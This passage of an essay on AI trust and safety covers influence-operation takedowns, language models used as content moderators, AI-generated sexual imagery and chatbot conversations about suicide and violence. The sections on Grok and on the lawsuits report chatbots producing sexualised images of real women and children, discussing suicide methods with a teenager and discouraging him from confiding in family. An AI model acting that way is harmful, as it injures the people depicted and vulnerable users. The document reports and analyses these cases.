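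This essay is by four Microsoft researchers, who say they collected no new data. They cite one study in which red teamers, moderators and data labellers faced similar psychological difficulties, and acknowledge that there is little other evidence. The parallel is also incomplete, because the first social networks had no experienced moderators to consult, whereas Anthropic asked trust and safety professionals to help design protections for its online workers. Such advice makes it easier to avoid the platforms' mistakes, but contractors and volunteers still get only the protection the organiser decides to provide.

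Some researchers hope to automate the unpleasant part of the job. Gillespie and colleagues doubt it can be fully automated, and they expect partial automation to make the remaining testers easier to overlook and to divert money from caring for them.

### Organised misuse

Nimmo specialises in threat investigation, which means tracing an organised group's accounts and methods to remove the whole group. Investigators at AI companies work with different evidence from those at social media companies. When Nimmo worked at Meta, he could see fake accounts and their audiences. He can now see groups preparing their material at OpenAI, including drafts, translations and internal paperwork, but has to look elsewhere to learn what happened to the posts.

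OpenAI published its first report on covert influence operations in May 2024, after banning accounts tied to five of them in three months, according to NPR's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*. Two were Russian, and the others came from China, Iran and a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. They used ChatGPT to write comments, translate articles, invent biographies for fake accounts and fix code. All of them mixed AI text with other material, and none reached a large audience of real people. Some of the Chinese network's posts drew replies only from its own fake accounts. Nimmo told NPR that AI helps with volume and translation but does not solve distribution. Meta, which can see whom the posts reach, reported the same week that the use of AI had not made these networks harder to disrupt.

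The reports soon expanded to cover scams, hacking and fake job applications. OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes ten cases, four of them probably from China. One Chinese operation produced both posts and the replies to them. It generated 220 comments for a TikTok video smearing a Pakistani activist, and the video showed 199 comments. Its members also had ChatGPT write a performance review of the operation. In another case, a marketing company in the Philippines posted thousands of short comments, mainly praising President Marcos. Most got no reaction, but videos on the company's TikTok channels had between fewer than 100 and more than a million views. OpenAI treats such numbers with caution because the operators were faking engagement.

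In October 2025 Nimmo called the overall change "evolution rather than revolution", since most groups were fitting AI into what they already did. He also described an operation that stopped posting for about ten weeks after OpenAI banned it. Its accounts then resumed posting with text that OpenAI's models had not written, and some months later Anthropic announced that it had caught the same group.

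OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reports as a main finding that operators combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models for different steps. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model.

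The 2026 cases also support Nimmo's view of distribution. Some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The number of views seems to have depended mostly on how popular the posting account was.

OpenAI can report only the misuse it detects, and it chooses which cases to publish. It may miss careful groups, and it cannot see groups that run a model on their own computers. Its reports therefore cannot show how common organised misuse is or whether it is growing. Clumsy operations are easier to catch, which may partly explain why the reported ones had small audiences. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in concluding that its product gives propagandists little help. Its evidence on scams is even weaker. A Cambodian romance scam appeared to be handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but those figures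 come from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT.

### Language models as moderators

AI companies have also changed the tools of moderation. A traditional classifier is trained on thousands of posts that people have labelled under a policy, but not on the policy itself. If the policy changes, staff must label new examples and retrain the classifier. A language model can instead take the written policy and a post as input and return a decision, so staff can change the rules by editing the policy.

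OpenAI proposed a method for refining content policies with GPT-4 in *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023), whose acknowledgments include Willner. Policy experts write a policy and label a small set of posts. GPT-4 then labels the same posts using only the policy. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the policy, rewrite it and repeat the test. OpenAI said this cut the time needed to revise a policy from months to hours.

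Suppose a gaming forum bans "posts that help people cheat". A user explains how an old cheat worked and adds that last week's update disabled it. The human reviewer allows the post, but the AI model removes it because it describes a cheating method. Both decisions fit the rule, which doesn't address cheats that no longer work. The forum adds an exception for such cheats, and the model now allows the post. Another user then explains how to undo the update so that the old cheat works again. The revised rule still bans this post, and both the reviewer and the model remove it.

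In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download and run with their own policy. The models return a decision and the reasoning behind it, which helps staff find flaws in a rule. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that this reasoning can contain invented content.

At Willner's company, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, instead trained a much smaller model that answers only yes or no, in under a fifth of a second. They gave it the same posts under contradictory policies, with opposite correct answers, so that it had to use the policy rather than general patterns in what looks offensive. To remove ambiguity from each policy, they had one AI system reword it and another label posts under both versions. People read only the posts on which the labels differed.

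Researchers usually score these tools by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the tool flags. A tool has to do well on both to get a high F1. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) used F1 to score tools on real posts from the social network Bluesky, which they labelled by hand.

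| Tool | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Several policies at once, OpenAI's own test | 46.3% correct under every policy |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | ToxicChat, requests to a chatbot | F1 79.3% |
| CoPE | Hate speech, Zentropi's own test | F1 91% |
| CoPE | Hate speech, outside test (Ethos) | F1 84% |
| CoPE | Harassment, Zentropi's own test | F1 73% |
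| Gemini 3.5 | 1,000 random Bluesky posts | F1 60% |
| Bluesky's existing system | The same 1,000 posts | F1 22% |

The scores are not directly comparable because the test material differs so much. On posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful, every leading model that Majumdar and colleagues tested scored about 92%. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, only 27 broke the rules, so even a few wrong flags could lower precision substantially, and Gemini's precision was 55%. The random sample is the more realistic test of daily moderation, although 27 posts are a small basis for a precise score. Bluesky's own system wrongly flagged none of the posts in that sample but caught only 12% of the violations.

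*BELLS-O* (2026), an outside comparison, shows the benefit of supplying a policy. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model detected 94% of harmful exchanges about privacy, against 46% for OpenAI's standard moderation classifier, which has fixed categories. These rates do not account for false alarms.

OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning about every post on a large platform would take too much computing, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Internally, it uses small classifiers to pick out suspicious material and sends only that material to Safety Reasoner. CoPE can run on a single consumer graphics card, but its developers have tested it only on English text.

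How well a model moderates depends heavily on the quality of the written policy. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed enforcement rules to Bluesky's short definitions, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and F1 rose by up to 25%. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that large platforms already write their rules as strict codes because frontline moderators are allowed almost no discretion. Such codes also suit models, but the CoPE team left out any rule that depends on a claim's truth or its author's intent. The team's results therefore do not show that a model can take over decisions about misinformation or satire.

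## Moderating synthetic sexual images and chatbot conversations

Trust and safety specialists expected generative AI to help abusers before it helped the people fighting them. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler et al., 2026) reports on five six-hour workshops with 43 experts, held between March 2024 and January 2025, each covering one field of harm. Participants described memorable experiences with generative AI and changes they expected within two years, then discussed how attackers might use it. Most groups ended by writing optimistic stories about AI preventing harm.

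The experts expected attackers to produce more material with less skill. A romance scammer could supervise chatbots writing to many people, rather than writing to a few personally. Anyone with a single photograph online could become the target of a fake sexual image. One child safety specialist recalled recognising the victim in a new, almost photorealistic set of abuse images. The victim had been abused years earlier and was by then an adult.

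The experts hoped AI would help defenders by sorting reports, covering languages with few moderators, tracing scammers' payments and sparing reviewers the worst images. They also saw risks. One feared that executives would see cheap software remove the obvious hate speech, mistake the remaining coded hate speech for harmless posts, and dismiss the people who could understand it. Another pointed out that easy cases, which AI might take over, help train new moderators.

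| Field | What the experts expected from generative AI |
|---|---|
| Child safety | New images overwhelm defences built for a limited stock of known ones |
| Scams | Both sides gain and their arms race continues |
| Violent extremism | Both sides gain, at many steps from propaganda to planning attacks |
| Hate and harassment | Abuse strains defences that had already failed, though models that understand context could later transform them |
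| Election integrity | A modest change, since false claims were already abundant and hard to moderate |

These are expectations, and many of the defensive uses were still ideas. Four of the five authors work at Google, which develops generative AI, and the workshops took place in its offices. Asking for optimistic stories also made hopeful answers more likely. Each field had only one group, and the groups met in different parts of the world, so some differences between fields may be differences between groups.

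### Known images and new ones

The child safety group's concern comes from the way platforms find abuse images. Hash matching compares an image's fingerprint with a list of fingerprints from images that people have already confirmed as illegal. Software such as PhotoDNA bases each fingerprint on the image's visual pattern, so it can still recognise a resized copy.

The software checks an image's fingerprint against a list, so it misses a newly generated image, however plainly illegal it would look to a person. Once someone adds the new fingerprint, platforms can catch copies, but the offender can generate another image in seconds. The method worked well while the same images kept circulating (a few hundred thousand, by an estimate that Kelley and colleagues cite). Detecting new images requires a classifier, which makes mistakes. One participant also feared that current detection tools would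 fail once offenders adopted a different kind of image generator.

American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's page *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI services sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, none of which had information investigators could act on. A later version of the page gives "more than 400,000" for 2025, which would make the increase from 2024 about sixfold instead of 22-fold.

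| Subject of the 2025 reports, without Amazon's 1.1 million | Reports |
|---|---|
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, no text prompt included | 145,000+ |
| Users uploading a file and prompting for abuse material | 30,000+ |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
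| Connected with AI, but use unclear | 200,000+ |

The totals count reports, not images, offenders or children. OpenAI says it may file several reports about one user or image, and may also file supplements to earlier reports. Part of the rise may come from companies searching harder. About half of the 400,000 reports do not show how the person used AI.

Companies also fail to identify much of the synthetic content they report. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies labelled just over 11,000. The label helps police work out whether a picture shows a child in danger now. Synthetic images can also have real victims. According to NCMEC, more than 275 directly affected children were identified in 2024 and 2025, many of them targeted by someone they knew.

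The data used to build the models included some abuse material. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,200 suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, a public list of links to over five billion online images. Developers had used the list to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion. Outside checks confirmed about 1,000 of the images. LAION, the non-profit that compiled the list, withdrew it, then released a cleaned version in August 2024.

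In April 2024 companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI adopted voluntary design commitments drawn up by two non-profits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human. The companies promised to keep child sexual abuse material out of training data, test whether their models could produce it, and continue checking after release. However, they cannot recall models that people have already downloaded. Even without abuse material in its training data, a model that has learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography may be able to combine the two.

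### Grok and X

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok and took over X in March 2025, so it controlled both the image generator and the platform where the pictures spread. Usually, different companies run the two. In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the altered pictures, some of which showed children, publicly in the same conversation.

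The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that it had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The *New York Times* put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million over nine days. Neither total is a count of victims, because one person could appear in many images and the campaign group's estimate includes pictures made from text alone.

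On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers, who could still use them to make abusive images. On 14 January it said it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Journalists could still get such images from Grok's separate app. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok that month. The British regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations.

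The company received every request and produced every picture, so it could have refused the request or checked the result before posting it. The difficulty of detecting new images therefore does not explain this case. X had lost four in five of its safety engineers after Musk's takeover, but that does not prove the cuts caused the failure. Releasing an image editor with weak limits was a product decision, and a larger moderation team would still have had to remove pictures that the company's own software kept making.

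### Removal within 48 hours

The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime in the United States to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, must identify the image, state that it is non-consensual, and sign the request. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies, which hash matching is well suited to find. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these removal requirements.

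The removal duty begins only when someone finds the picture and complains, and a new variation may need a new request. The law covers nudity and sexual acts, so many of Grok's bikini pictures would fall outside it. Civil liberties groups object that platforms have reason to remove lawful material too, because they have so little time to check a request and there is no specific penalty for a false one.

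Platforms' rules can prohibit content that the law allows. A participant in Kelley and colleagues' study helped a man whose blackmailer used an AI-generated image of him. The image was legal in the country where it was hosted, but it broke the platform's rules, and the platform removed it.

### Conversations about suicide

No other user can report a private chatbot conversation, so the AI company has to detect danger itself. It must also decide how to respond to a user who may need help more than a penalty.

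In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that its chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and failed to respond properly when he talked about suicide. In November 2025 the company ended open-ended chats for users under 18. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle her case and several others before trial.

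The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations or alerting anyone. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If both accounts are accurate, OpenAI's systems repeatedly detected signs of risk, but urging him to seek help did not prevent his death.

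OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a California court had combined a number of such cases into one proceeding and that lawyers planned to file more. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that by September 2026 NPR had counted more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms suffered or caused by chatbot users.

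In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applies this share to roughly 800 million weekly users:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

OpenAI calls its figures rough. A share this small is sensitive to error, because wrongly counting one user in a thousand would account for 800,000 of the 1.2 million.

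A classifier that catches 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would find 1.08 million of them and flag almost 8 million others, so about seven in eight alerts would be false. If staff spent five minutes on each alert, reviewing them all would take nearly 19,000 people working 40 hours a week. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about 800,000 false alerts, more than two in five of the total.

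The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds. Showing a helpline number to someone who does not need it does little harm, so a company can do that on weak evidence. Calling a parent or the police needs much stronger evidence, but requiring it means missing some people who need help. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admits that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block harmful content, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity.

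OpenAI has since changed the model with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and says that responses that didn't meet its standards fell by 65–80%, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Parents who link their account to a teenager's may now receive an alert if the system and human reviewers detect acute distress, but they cannot read the conversations.

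OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also hired ThroughLine, a New Zealand company that connects users at risk with a nearby human-run service. It keeps a list of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). Its founder, Elliot Taylor, warns against simply ending the conversation. People tell chatbots things they are too embarrassed to tell another person, and if the conversation stops there, nobody else may learn that they need help.

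### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two people at home and six at a school, then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's automated system had flagged the account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit that Bond quotes. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes conversations about violent scenarios and a staff debate over reporting them. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some of them wanted to contact the police. Edelson is the law firm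 representing victims, so its account is partisan.

OpenAI banned the account but did not call the police. Its threshold for calling them was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), told the Canadian government that the company had not identified planning that was both credible and imminent. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. The company found it only after the attacker's name became public.

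In 30 lawsuits filed on 2 September 2026, people who were at the school allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the company's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says that Lehane had no part in the decision, that the investigators report to Kwon, and that public relations played no role.

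British Columbia filed its own suit later that month, asserting that a single call to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). It is uncertain what officers could have done eight months before the attack. The conversations would help outsiders judge the decision, but the province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share them with her government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

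OpenAI had begun revising its referral rules before the attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and staff can refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under the new rules. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. DW reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police.

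### When to call the police

One argument for referring users to the police earlier is that OpenAI's reviewers can read the conversation, but the police may be able to find out whether the user owns a gun or has threatened anyone before. A ban alone does not give the police that chance, and it may lead the user to switch to another account or chatbot.

The first argument against referring chatbot users to the police is that innocent people could far outnumber attackers among those flagged. Suppose 1,000 of 800 million users are planning an attack, and a classifier flags 900 of them but also one in a thousand of the rest. It would flag nearly 800,000 innocent people, almost 900 for every attacker it found. Many might be novelists, frightened students or people venting anger. OpenAI has said that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. Users who expect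 a police visit may also stop disclosing violent thoughts or move to a service with less oversight.

This arithmetic is a strong argument against automatic referral, but it applies less to Tumbler Ridge. Several people had already reviewed that account, and a case that reaches such a review is far more likely to be dangerous than an ordinary flag. Lowering the threshold for referring reviewed cases would send the police far fewer names than automatic referral would. Whether that is still too many depends on how many similar cases reviewers see and how many of those users later attack someone.

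OpenAI has not published those numbers. *Trust & transparency*, its public summary page, lists 126,597 CyberTipline reports and 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, but not how many users OpenAI referred to the police on its own initiative. The B.C. government (2026) wants Canada-wide reporting thresholds for all AI companies. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them.
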